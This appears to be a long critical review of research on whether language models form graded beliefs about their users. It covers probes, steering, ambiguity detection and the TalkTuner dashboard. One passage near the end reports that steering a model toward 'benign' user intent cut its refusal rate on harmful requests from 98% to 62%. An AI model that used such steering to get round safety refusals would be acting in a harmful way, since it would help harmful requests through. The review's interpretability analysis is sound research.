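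In the fifth round, the Bayes-tuned model matched the Bayesian assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the choice-tuned model and near chance for the starting model. The Bayes-tuned model's mistakes were also closer to the assistant's ranking. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third choice 17%, while the choice-tuned model gave them 48% and 26%.

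The researchers then compared how uncertain the models and the assistant were about which flight to recommend. They turned the assistant's totals into probabilities for the three flights and calculated their entropy. The entropy of the Bayes-tuned model's output had a correlation of 0.61 with the assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the choice-tuned model.

This uncertainty is about the flight, not the user. An assistant can know the user's weights exactly and still be unsure between two flights with nearly equal totals, or know little about the user and be confident because one flight is the cheapest, shortest and most convenient. The 0.61 shows that the Bayes-tuned model recognizes close calls, but it could do that with only a single guess for each weight.

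Both tuned models were more decisive than the assistant. The Bayes-tuned model gave its recommended flight an average probability of 0.74 and the choice-tuned model 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the tuned models may be less sensitive to fine differences in uncertainty.

However, the 0.46 depends on how sharply the conversion to probabilities favors higher totals, which the researchers can set as they like. The models' outputs matched best when the researchers made it four times as sharp. The assistant's recommendation is also right 81% of the time, so 0.46 is far too low as an estimate of the chance that the user will prefer that flight. The Bayes-tuned model's 0.74 is close to its 76% accuracy in Qiu and colleagues' test, while the choice-tuned model's 0.72 is well above its 61% accuracy. The probabilities and accuracies come from different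 tests, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that only the choice-tuned model is clearly overconfident.

### Reading whole distributions

Most probes in earlier sections were trained on one correct label per conversation. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead trained linear probes to reproduce the assistant's whole belief about each feature, a distribution over the five possible weights. They scored the probes by KL divergence. A probe that always gave each weight a probability of 1/5 would score 0.62 or 0.63 for three of the features and 0.77 for the number of stops.

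For the belief before the user's last choice, the divergence was 0.25 in the Bayes-tuned model and 0.40 in the choice-tuned one. For the belief after that choice, it was 0.35 and 0.45. As the researchers describe the setup, they read the hidden states before the user revealed the last choice. The second pair of figures therefore measures how well the hidden states predict a belief that depends partly on a choice not yet in the model's input, which may be why the divergence is higher.

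The beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25 of 42. In the starting model, the probes did about as badly as the one that ignores the conversation. The starting model processed the same text, so if the probes had calculated the beliefs from the wording alone, they should have succeeded there too.

The starting model can apparently work out something about the user when asked, even though it doesn't do so in a form the probes can read while it picks a flight. Qiu and colleagues asked it questions like "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and used the probabilities it gave to the five numbers as its belief. When they applied the assistant's rule to these beliefs, the resulting recommendations were right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the model's own recommendations.

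The probes' results on tuned models meet part of the matching test from the previous section, but the evidence that the models hold the right amount of uncertainty is weaker. Tsvilodub and colleagues made some users choose at random in one round or in three, which should leave the assistant less sure. The readings from both tuned models still showed too much certainty. For the Bayes-tuned model, the divergence was 0.52 with one random choice and 0.58 with three.

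The researchers suspect that the probes are at fault because they were trained only on users who choose consistently. When the researchers raised each probability to the power of about 0.2 and rescaled, the divergence fell to 0.083 and 0.059. But this correction turns a belief of 90% and 10% into one of 61% and 39%, so it would bring almost any reading close to a correct belief that is nearly flat.

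The readings also can't rule out that the model stores only a tally of past choices, which the probe converts into a distribution. One experiment, which blocked attention between parts of the conversation in two ways, makes a tally somewhat more plausible. The model's agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when it could use only the latest choice and whatever it had carried forward from earlier rounds, but only to 0.68 when it could gather evidence from all rounds at once. The model therefore seems to rely more on going back over the choices than on updating a belief round by round. Both methods give the same answer under Bayes' rule, so this isn't evidence against a graded belief, but the model need not have a finished belief before the last round.

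### Editing and swapping beliefs

To test whether the models use these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues edited them. For each feature, they averaged the model's hidden states over the 500 training conversations in which the assistant believed most strongly that the weight was high, and did the same for a low weight. In a new conversation, they then replaced the hidden states in eight layers with an equal mix of the original states and one of these averages. They did this at the token where the user reveals the fourth choice and at the next 32 tokens.

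Such an edit should change only some recommendations. For example, if the edit makes the model believe that the user likes long flights, the model should switch only where a longer flight now has the highest total. The assistant's recommendation changed in 31% to 38% of the conversations, depending on the feature. The researchers averaged two rates: how often the model switched to the same flight as the assistant when it should have, and how often it kept its recommendation when it should have. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.50.

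The Bayes-tuned model scored 0.77, with little variation between features, and the choice-tuned model scored 0.52 (0.54 in the appendix). Random vectors of the same size hardly changed any answers. Since the model had to switch to one particular flight, general disruption would not have produced a high score. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but editing it no longer had any effect.

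The researchers chose the layers, tokens and strength to suit the Bayes-tuned model. The choice-tuned model may use its beliefs at other layers or tokens, so its 0.52 doesn't show that those beliefs are unused.

Next, Tsvilodub and colleagues swapped beliefs between the models. Editing the choice-tuned model with the Bayes-tuned model's averages raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61. Edits in the other direction lowered the Bayes-tuned model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. If the models differed only in the quality of their beliefs, the better beliefs should have raised the choice-tuned model's score to 0.77. They conclude that the two models also differ in how well they turn beliefs into recommendations. But a vector from one model may also work poorly in another, even when both come from the same starting model, and this would lower the scores in both directions.

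The correct answer for these edits came from setting the assistant's weight for the feature to 1 or −1 outright, so a model with only a point guess for each weight could pass. These edits therefore fall short of the editing test described earlier, which changes the model's uncertainty but not its best guess.

The flight task would allow the stricter test. Researchers could change the belief about duration from certainty in −0.5 to an even split between 0 and −1, which shouldn't affect the next recommendation. They would then let the user choose once more and check whether the model's later recommendations differ, as G and H do in the example above.

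### Handing the beliefs to a calculator

A model can make a bad recommendation because its belief is wrong or because it uses a good belief badly. To separate the two causes, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the beliefs their probes read from each model, averaged the weights and applied the assistant's exact rule to pick a flight. For the Bayes-tuned model, these picks agreed with the assistant's 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own picks. For the choice-tuned model, the figures were 78% and 69%.

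The Bayes-tuned model therefore seems to make nearly full use of its beliefs, while the choice-tuned model holds information that it doesn't fully use. The paper's title refers to this result, which concerns only the averages because the calculator discards the rest of the distribution.

The quality of the decoded beliefs did not predict the quality of the output in individual conversations. In a regression that controlled for the model, the divergence of the decoded belief explained almost none of the variation in how far the output was from the assistant's (R² of 0.02). Using the decoded probabilities for the three flights instead gave an R² of 0.46. The weak result for beliefs is not as damaging as it seems, because a decoded belief can have the wrong shape and still have the right average. But a good decoded belief does not guarantee a good recommendation in that conversation.

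The probes also treat the four features as independent. Suppose the remaining possible users care either only about price or only about duration. Separate distributions can show a 50% chance that each feature matters, but not that exactly one of them does. A model with only these distributions would make the same next recommendation, because the averages are the same, but it would learn less from the user's next choice. A model might represent this dependence between features, but these probes would not detect it.

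### Two other models

Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated most of the tests on tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows how often the calculator, using each model's decoded beliefs, agreed with the assistant, and how much this improved on the model's own recommendations.

| Model | Bayes-tuned: calculator | Gain over the model | Choice-tuned: calculator | Gain over the model |
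|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma, but in Qwen the Bayes-tuned model leaves as much of its information unused as the choice-tuned one. Editing the belief had a smaller effect in Llama than in Gemma, and in Qwen the score stayed near chance. The researchers write that their pattern holds across all three models. This is true of the recommendations and the decoded beliefs, but not of how Qwen uses those beliefs.

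Qiu and colleagues had already found that tuning Qwen on the assistant's guesses raised the accuracy of its recommendations from 37% to 68%. But when they asked the tuned model about the user's preferences and applied the assistant's rule to its answers, the accuracy was 36%, hardly better than guessing. The same procedure gave 72% for Gemma and Llama. Qwen got better at recommending flights without becoming able to state what the user likes. So, at least for Qwen, good recommendations are poor evidence that the model has a belief about the user that it also uses for other tasks.

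All three models are small, and the researchers tuned them specifically for this task, with users who follow a simple formula. The results show that a language model can learn to represent something close to a correct belief about its user, but not that ordinary chat models do so. Even these models showed little sign of it before tuning.

### How untuned models' stated beliefs move

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven untuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It tracked the beliefs the models stated in multiple-choice answers as evidence arrived, without reading any hidden states.

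In the simplest task, the model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts each flip from the ones before it. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (h + 1)/(t + 2). After eight heads in ten flips, for example, it is 9/12, or 0.75. The models' predictions nearly always moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Small models' predictions tended to stay too close to 0.5, while those of large models often went too far towards 0 or 1.

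Accuracy also depended on how the evidence was divided into messages, although it shouldn't have. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the average error relative to the correct probability was 0.26 when each flip came in its own message and 0.15 when flips came ten at a time. The difference between a running conversation and a single prompt was smaller in larger models.

A second task is closer to user modeling. The researchers grouped people from MovieLens, a public collection of movie ratings, into four types of viewer. They gave the model each type's average ratings, with labels in place of movie titles, then showed it 50 ratings by a new user. The model had to identify the user's type and predict the user's rating of another movie. The table shows how far its answers were from the correct distributions, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in percentage points. A score of 0 is a perfect match,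 and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were generally better at inferring the type, but their predictions were further from the correct one. Samanta and colleagues see this as a gap between inferring something about a user and using it, similar to the gap in the choice-tuned Gemma model.

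Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The models received only the average rating for each type, while the correct predictions used the full spread of ratings. If the correct probability of four stars is 40%, a model that is certain of four stars has a distance of 60, even if four stars is the best single guess. A small model that spreads its answers out would have a smaller distance without having more information about the user. Overconfidence could explain much of the distance in the second column, which would fit the coin results.

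The researchers also tested whether a graded belief about the type would improve the predictions. They had each model predict the rating once for each of the four types. They then either used only the prediction for the type to which the model gave the highest probability, or averaged all four predictions, weighted by the model's belief. After 50 ratings, the choice of method changed a model's average error by at most about 0.05 stars, so using only the most likely type was nearly as accurate on average as using the full distribution.

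## Looking for uncertainty about ordinary users and requests

The best evidence of graded beliefs in the flight task came from models specially trained to infer preferences. Most chat models lack this training. Most users also don't choose by a fixed rule, so nobody can calculate the correct belief about them. Researchers who study ordinary requests have mostly looked for a sign inside the model that a request is ambiguous, which is a simpler target than graded beliefs.

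Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and writes "Can you fix this?" They may want the model to correct the typos, make the letter more persuasive or cut it to one page. A model with a point guess picks one of these, say the typos. It might also hold a scalar warning, a single number for how ambiguous the request is. A model with a graded belief assigns each reading a probability, such as 0.5 for typos, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.1 for length.

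The model can ask a question whenever a scalar warning is high, but the number doesn't determine which question is best. If persuasion and length swapped probabilities, the best guess, its probability and the entropy (1.36 bits) would stay the same, but the best question would change. "Just the typos, or should I make it more persuasive?" covers 90% of the probability before the swap and only 60% after. The birdhouse example didn't have this problem because there were only two possible wishes, so the best guess and its probability determined the whole distribution.

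The warning can also be high when there is little uncertainty. "Can you fix this?" has three possible readings no matter who writes it, but if the user has just asked several questions about commas, their probabilities might be 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. A probe trained to detect requests with several readings could still flag this request, while a model with a graded belief should correct the typos.

### Ambiguity in one to three numbers

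Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, using two public datasets. AmbigQA pairs ambiguous questions with rewrites that spell out one reading. For example, one rewrite adds "NBA" to "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" SituatedQA has questions whose answers depend on a time or place. For each dataset, the researchers used 400 questions of each kind for training and 1,000 for testing.

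The input to the probes was the layer 14 hidden state, averaged over all the tokens in the question. Their accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 97.1% across Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

To find the entries of this average that mattered most to the probe, Zhang and colleagues ranked them by weight and added noise to the top few until accuracy dropped sharply. This took one entry in Mistral and Gemma and three in Llama. These entries, which the researchers call neurons, were the same for both datasets. Probes that used only these neurons were nearly as accurate as the full probes, and they also worked when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. They classified 88.7% to 98.5% of 1,000 mostly unambiguous trivia questions as clear.

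I suspect these probes partly measure question length. Rewrites that remove an ambiguity usually add words. In many transformers, a few entries of the hidden state are very large at the first token and ordinary everywhere else. If such an entry is 300 at the first token and near 0 elsewhere, its average is 30 over a ten-token question and 20 over a fifteen-token one, so a probe could infer the length from that one average. This would also explain why the same entries worked for both datasets and why, in Gemma, the signal was already strong at layer 2, before the model has done much processing. The researchers compared their probes with prompting and with other methods based on the model's representations, but not with a baseline that uses only the text, and question length alone would be a good one.

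The researchers also steered the models on 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that the models had answered directly. They computed the steering vector by comparing ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained, by refusing or asking for clarification, with clear ones. Steering with the whole vector made the models abstain on 53.6% to 93.2% of the questions. Changing only the one to three selected entries made Llama abstain on about half the questions, but the other two models on only 11.6% to 23.8%.

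Because the vector came partly from examples of abstaining, it may simply make the model less willing to answer. The researchers tested whether the probe would mistakenly flag clear questions, but not whether steering would make the model abstain on them. At best, these results show a scalar warning, and they don't show which sports league the model inferred.

AmbigQA would allow a closer test, because it lists the readings of each ambiguous question. Researchers could sample many answers from the model, record the share that fits each reading, and train a probe to predict those shares. If the probe worked on questions with the same number of readings and the same entropy but different shares, it would be detecting more than how ambiguous a question is.

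### Vague medical questions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to medical questions in *Mind the Ambiguity*. They took clear questions from three medical question sets and had GPT-4o make each one vague by leaving out clinical details, using broader terms or adding a mild contradiction. Human reviewers' agreement that the rewrites were fluent, ambiguous and still on topic exceeded 95%. The researchers then used 960 training questions to train a logistic probe to tell the clear and vague versions apart, based on the hidden state of the last token.

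In four models, the probe's AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on the two question sets used for training and between 0.89 and 1.00 on the third. When Liu and colleagues trained the probe on only one set and tested it on the others, the AUC was always at least 0.85. The models' own ratings of ambiguity were much less accurate, with AUCs from 0.44 to 0.83.

However, GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions, while the clear ones came from the original question sets. A probe could do well by recognizing GPT-4o's style or the missing clinical details. Testing the probe on a new set doesn't rule this out, because GPT-4o rewrote all three sets. As with the role-played conversations, a text classifier might score nearly as high.

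Liu and colleagues define uncertainty as the entropy of the distribution over answers, but they train their probe on labels of 0 for clear questions and 1 for vague ones. They argue that the probe can still learn degrees of uncertainty because its sigmoid gives values between 0 and 1. Any logistic probe gives such values, even if the model distinguishes only two cases. Calibration is another reason for caution. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe ranked vague questions above clear ones almost perfectly on the third question set, which was new to it (AUC 0.999), but its readings were off by an average of 25 percentage points, up from 5 on one of the training sets.

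In the researchers' example, a user asks how to treat a red, itchy rash, and the probe gives a score of 0.82. The system asks for the user's age, medical history, current medications, recent exposures and several other things. After the user explains that the rash appeared when they tried a scented lotion and isn't spreading, the score drops to 0.39 and the model recommends a cream for an allergic reaction. We would expect such a long list of requests from a system that detects only that information is missing. A system that assigned probabilities to an allergy, eczema and an infection could have asked about new lotions first.

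The researchers also simulated clarification by replacing each flagged question with its clear version, which raised the accuracy of the models' answers by 4.8 to 17.5 percentage points. But every question in this test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have caught at least as many. The test therefore doesn't show that the probe is good at deciding when to ask.

### Directions that change judgments of ambiguity

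A probe that detects missing details may not work on sentences with two meanings. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used 1,133 pairs of sentences, 907 for training. Each pair has an ambiguous sentence, such as "John and Anna are married", and a version with one meaning, such as "John and Anna are married to each other". They asked seven models whether each sentence was ambiguous, and subtracted the average hidden state for the clear sentences from the average for the ambiguous ones. They did this separately for four kinds of ambiguity, including words with several meanings and unclear grammar.

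To test the resulting directions, Nikas and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards calling a sentence ambiguous:

ψ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

The researchers pushed the hidden state towards "ambiguous" and then by the same amount towards "clear", and recorded the difference in ψ. A vector that just makes the model output "yes" would produce the same difference for ambiguous and clear sentences. They therefore defined selectivity as the average difference for ambiguous sentences minus the average for clear ones. If the averages were 1.0 and 0.8, for example, the selectivity would be 0.2.

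The directions had a larger effect on ambiguous sentences, but Nikas and colleagues describe this selective effect as weak. They also chose the layer with the highest selectivity for each model, which tends to exaggerate the effect. These layers were mostly in the lower middle of the network.

In one of their examples, the vector made the model express uncertainty about a question that didn't warrant it. The model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, it said that there was no ambiguity. With the vector added, it called the phrase slightly ambiguous and invented a 15th Dalai Lama, born in 1965, as a second reading. It still gave the right answer, but lowered its confidence from 5 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

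Nikas and colleagues then tested whether the directions could make models' confidence better match their accuracy. For Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, steering with a vector twice as long as a typical hidden state reduced the calibration error from 0.543 to 0.458. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.127. Fine-tuning that discouraged changes outside the ambiguity directions reduced it to 0.090, compared with 0.136 for random directions. The ambiguity directions seem to help, but most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning.

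The researchers say any conclusion about whether models cleanly represent ambiguity is preliminary, and they did not compare ambiguity with difficulty or other kinds of uncertainty. Their directions are weak evidence of a scalar warning that affects what the model says. Distinguishing four kinds of ambiguity could make the warning a little more informative, for example by indicating that the problem is a word rather than the grammar, but it still wouldn't give the probability of each meaning.

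### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

A model could detect that a request is ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether ten models recognized ambiguous questions and whether they asked about the ambiguity. It used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. The models first answered the questions, and GPT-5-nano checked whether each reply contained a clarifying question. In a separate test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

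| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
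| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Apart from GPT-4, all ten models called between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. With relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the highest clarification rate fell to 2.4%. The models also rarely refused to answer.

The gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking for clarification is large, but some of these models can't be said to know which questions are ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called 69.7% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2% of the clear ones, so its judgments barely distinguish the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them best, with a difference of only 24 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, but it asked slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

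Some of the false alarms may come from the prompt, which told the models that they were experts at analyzing ambiguity and listed several ways a question could be ambiguous. The models almost never asked clarifying questions, perhaps partly because they were supposed to answer directly. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful, which is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. The models are also fairly old, so newer ones may ask more often.

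Asking the user what they meant might not have helped much on these questions. GPT-4.1 answered 53.2% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 55.0% of the rewrites that spell out a single reading. The first figure may be inflated, because an ambiguous question has several acceptable answers and a model can match one without knowing which the user wanted. But learning which award the user meant doesn't help a model that doesn't know who won it in 2018.

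Su and Cardie's yes-or-no judgments give even less information than a scalar warning, since they don't show how ambiguous the model finds a question. The prompt did ask for a list of possible readings, which is closer to what a model needs to ask a good question, but it didn't ask for their probabilities. Ordinary chat models rarely ask for clarification, which also makes the editing test harder to run on them. Editing a model's uncertainty may not change its visible behavior, so researchers would have to look for smaller changes in its next-word probabilities.

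### How uncertain elicited beliefs are

Each multiple-choice belief in Holmov and colleagues' work is a distribution over several possible values, so it gives more information than a warning. These beliefs are also directly about the user, such as whether the user is hostile, trusts AI, or wants the truth rather than confirmation.

Across 13 attributes, the normalized entropy of these beliefs averaged between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on the model. For a question with two options, 0.44 corresponds to probabilities of about 91% and 9%, and 0.76 to about 78% and 22%. Holmov and colleagues take these averages, which are well below 1, as a sign that the beliefs are informative. The averages are also well above 0, which could suggest that the beliefs are graded.

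But the researchers calculated the entropy after averaging the answers to differently worded and ordered versions of each question, so it mixes uncertainty with inconsistency. Suppose a model is asked whether the user trusts AI, and it gives "trusting" a probability of 0.95 in three versions of the question and 0.05 in the fourth. Each answer is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.29, but the average probability is 0.725, which has an entropy of 0.85. About two-thirds of the 0.85 comes from the disagreement between versions.

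This example is realistic, because about a quarter of the versions disagreed with the majority answer. Inconsistent but confident answers could account for much of the reported entropy. Researchers could separate inconsistency from uncertainty by calculating the entropy of each answer before averaging. If the entropy stayed high, the model would be expressing uncertainty even when the question was fixed. User intent would be the best attribute to start with, because it was the most consistent and inconsistency could explain less of its entropy.

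The compressed vector that Holmov and colleagues extract from the hidden state might not be graded, even if the elicited beliefs are. They train the vector to reproduce whole distributions, but the reading test scores only the top answer, so the published accuracy doesn't show whether the vector is graded. They also used a score for top answers to choose the final version of their matrices, and their check on new conversations compares only the top answers of the two copies of the model. Reporting the KL divergence on new conversations would help, especially alongside the divergence for a copy that is told only the top answer and how often, on average, the model is right to be sure of it.

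One result looks more like a scalar warning about the user. In all three models, the direction from adversarial to benign intent nearly coincided with the directions from skeptical to trusting, from hostile to conversational, and from low to high tolerance of AI errors. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91. In Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt's position along the intent direction predicted whether the model would refuse it, with an AUC of 0.94 on 390 prompts. Steering the model towards "benign" lowered its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Steering with a gender vector or with random vectors lowered it to 87%.

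The model therefore seems to use a single number related to how suspicious the user is. But the four directions may overlap partly because of the data. About half of the conversations were adversarial prompts and the rest were ordinary chats, and these two groups would differ in all four respects at once. The number is also hard to interpret as a probability, because a middling value could represent either uncertainty about whether the user is hostile or confidence that the user is mildly hostile.

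### When the user changes during a conversation

A graded belief should also shift gradually when the evidence is mixed. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* seems to offer a test, because a user of a different age takes over partway through its conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 48 conversations in which the new user announces the change and 48 in which they don't. In each, the first user sends two messages and the second sends three. As described earlier, the age probe on Llama-3.2-3B followed announced changes almost at once and unannounced ones within two turns on average.

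A fast change doesn't help distinguish a graded belief from a point guess. If someone writes "Hi, this is his mother", a model with a graded belief should become nearly certain that it is now talking to an adult, and a model with a point guess would switch too. Unannounced changes are more informative. In one conversation that passed from a child to an adult, the probe still favored "adolescent" after the adult had sent two messages.

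A model that has read a child's questions about a teddy bear and then a memo about project deadlines should divide its belief between "child" and "adult", with little left for "adolescent", so a reading of "adolescent" is the wrong kind of uncertainty. The hidden states in this study form a smooth progression by age, so those for a mixture of childish and adult text could fall in the middle, where the probe reads "adolescent". That would be a single guess that shifts with the text rather than a belief spread over two possibilities. However, this is only one conversation, and the author published step-by-step readings for just a few.

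A commenter on the post worried that the probe might be picking up the topic and the sentence appended during training, and asked for F1 scores and results on conversations unlike the training data. The published examples support the worry about topic. In the announced change, the mother keeps talking about dinosaurs but says who she is. In the unannounced one, the conversation jumps from a teddy bear to a company memo. A probe that detected only explicit statements and typical topics would register both changes. A better test would have an adult take over without saying so and keep talking about dinosaurs.

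The author also asked the model directly for the user's age group. It answered "child" for most of the 600 conversations, whatever the user's age. It also did poorly when it had to include a code word for the age group. Pushing the hidden states towards the correct age group improved both results, but this gives the model the answer, so it doesn't show that the model already had it. The study shows that the probe's reading follows the conversation, which would also happen if the model had never represented the user's age. It doesn't show a scalar warning or a graded belief, because the correct belief isn't known and so much of the evidence is in the topic.

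## Showing the readings to users

Users know their own age and what they meant to ask, so they can often tell at once when a chatbot's reading of them is wrong. Chen and colleagues built a prototype called TalkTuner to study how people react to seeing these readings and how they use controls to change them.

The researchers didn't expect the readings to be fully reliable. They compared them to early gas gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel left.

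### TalkTuner

The screen has an ordinary chat with LLaMa2Chat-13B on the right and a dashboard on the left. For age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, the dashboard shows the most likely category and a percentage, which the researchers describe as the chatbot's confidence. Users have to open a menu to see the other categories. All four attributes start at "unknown", and the readings update after every turn.

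Arrows beside each percentage let the user pin a category. For example, one arrow sets "male" to 100% and the other sets it to 0%. The chatbot then rewrites its answer. Labels mark the pinned attributes and the changed answers.

The readings come from the appended-sentence probes, while a pin adds a vector from the end-of-message probes to the hidden states. The "100%" shown after a pin therefore indicates that the vector is being added and is not a reading. Adding it may produce hidden states that no real user's conversation would.

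### How well the readings fitted real people

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 11 women and 8 men. Seventeen were under 35, 16 were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. All had used chatbots.

Each participant asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat for one task, the chat with readings for another, and the chat with readings and controls for the third. The researchers randomized the tasks, but everyone seems to have used the interfaces in the same order. Participants thought aloud as they worked, filled out questionnaires after the first and third interfaces, and gave a short interview at the end.

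After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched what participants reported about themselves 78% of the time on average. On role-played conversations, the same probes had scored between 94% and 98%. The researchers didn't ask participants about socioeconomic status, so the accuracy of that reading is unknown.

All 19 participants had a college degree, and probably all fell in the dashboard's "adult" range of 18 to 64. A display that always showed "adult" and "college" and chose gender at random would have scored about 83%, higher than the dashboard's 78%. Some errors may have come from the model rather than the probes, as with the man who kept getting suggestions for dresses. But the study gives no reason to think the dashboard identifies users' characteristics accurately.

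The readings were also less accurate for women, averaging 58.6% over all turns compared with 70.4% for men. Accuracy for men rose steadily during the conversation, while accuracy for women barely improved. Of the six women who wrote more than four messages, the probes misread three. One asked for camping ideas and another said she didn't own any dresses, and the dashboard showed both as men with some schooling. The dashboard changed its reading of the third to "male" after she mentioned enjoying outdoor activities. Chen and colleagues caution that the gap may not be statistically significant with so few people. Still, the three errors follow familiar stereotypes, which could come from LLaMa2Chat or from the role-played conversations used to train the probes.

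### Trust, control and bias

Participants liked the dashboard, rating their wish to see the readings in future at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the dashboard than without it, though novelty may explain part of this if the dashboard always came last. Eight were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate, and seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. Five preferred clicking a button to typing out who they were in a prompt.

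Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its internal model described them correctly. This is only partly sensible, because a chatbot that correctly identifies a user as a woman in her twenties may still give her wrong information about flights.

Nearly half of the participants found some form of bias, and discovering stereotyped answers often lowered their trust. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days after he set his socioeconomic status towards "low". Another got much shorter answers when she lowered the education level or the status. Three participants got more detailed answers with gender set to male. A fourth, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her own profile.

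Most of these discoveries came from pinning, so they have the same weakness as the Hawaii example, where a push in an unrelated direction might also have shortened the answers. They are still useful leads. Chen and colleagues hadn't anticipated the shortened trip, and researchers could follow it up by changing what users write instead of the hidden states.

Participants didn't always want the chatbot to ignore who they were. One man who got suggestions for dresses would have welcomed stereotypical advice for men. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good design for such users may give them understanding and control rather than automatically remove all bias.

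Five participants said they were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot infer their demographics. Six said the display could be unpleasant, particularly when it was wrong, and one added that a poor user might have to mark themselves as "low" to correct it. Seven worried about privacy, including three who worried about targeted advertising. Some of the same people still preferred to know. One said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it stay invisible.

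Participants also suggested finer categories, including non-binary gender and ethnicity. The interviews touched on stopping the user model from affecting the chatbot's answers at all, which TalkTuner doesn't offer. Setting "male" to 0% pushes the model away from that category but doesn't stop gender from affecting the answer.

### What the percentage means

A user who sees "male, 94%" could take it to mean that 94 out of 100 people who write like this are men, which would be right only if the probe is well calibrated on the people who actually use the chatbot. The user could also think the chatbot is 94% sure, but a probe's confidence may not match the model's uncertainty. Or they could think the answer is strongly tailored to men, but the probe doesn't measure the reply.

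TalkTuner's age probes were trained on equal numbers of children, adolescents, adults and older adults. Suppose a probe gives "child" a probability of 60%, and this is well calibrated for a population in which a quarter of users are children. The evidence raised the odds that the user is a child from 1:3 to 1.5:1, a factor of 4.5. If only 2% of a chatbot's real users are children, the same evidence gives a probability of about 8%, but the dashboard would still show "child, 60%", mostly to adults.

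Correcting the number for the real mix of users would make it a better guess about the person, but not necessarily a better guide to how the chatbot is responding, because it may be treating all of these users as children. A designer has to decide whether to show the guess about the person or how the chatbot is treating them. For someone trying to understand an odd reply, "the chatbot is answering as if you were a child" is more useful. To support that statement, researchers would have to train the probe on the model's own guesses about users and show that replies change with the reading.

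Showing only the top category also hides close calls. If separate probes give "adolescent" 55% and "adult" 52%, the user sees "adolescent, 55%" and can't tell that "adult" scored almost as high. Displaying several possibilities requires a single probe that outputs a probability distribution across all the categories, and that probe has to be tested on conversations where the evidence is mixed.

The dashboard shows "unknown" at the start because nobody has written anything yet. To show "not enough evidence" later in the conversation, it would need probes with a "no information" class, like those in *Reading Between the Prompts*.

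Real chats often give only thin evidence about the user. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model list users' attributes from their conversations and asked people to judge the results. The judges found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Of the 1,225 cases they marked as uncertain, 54% were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user is learning French. In another 16%, the model mistook the content of a task, such as work experience in a fictional cover letter, for a fact about the user.

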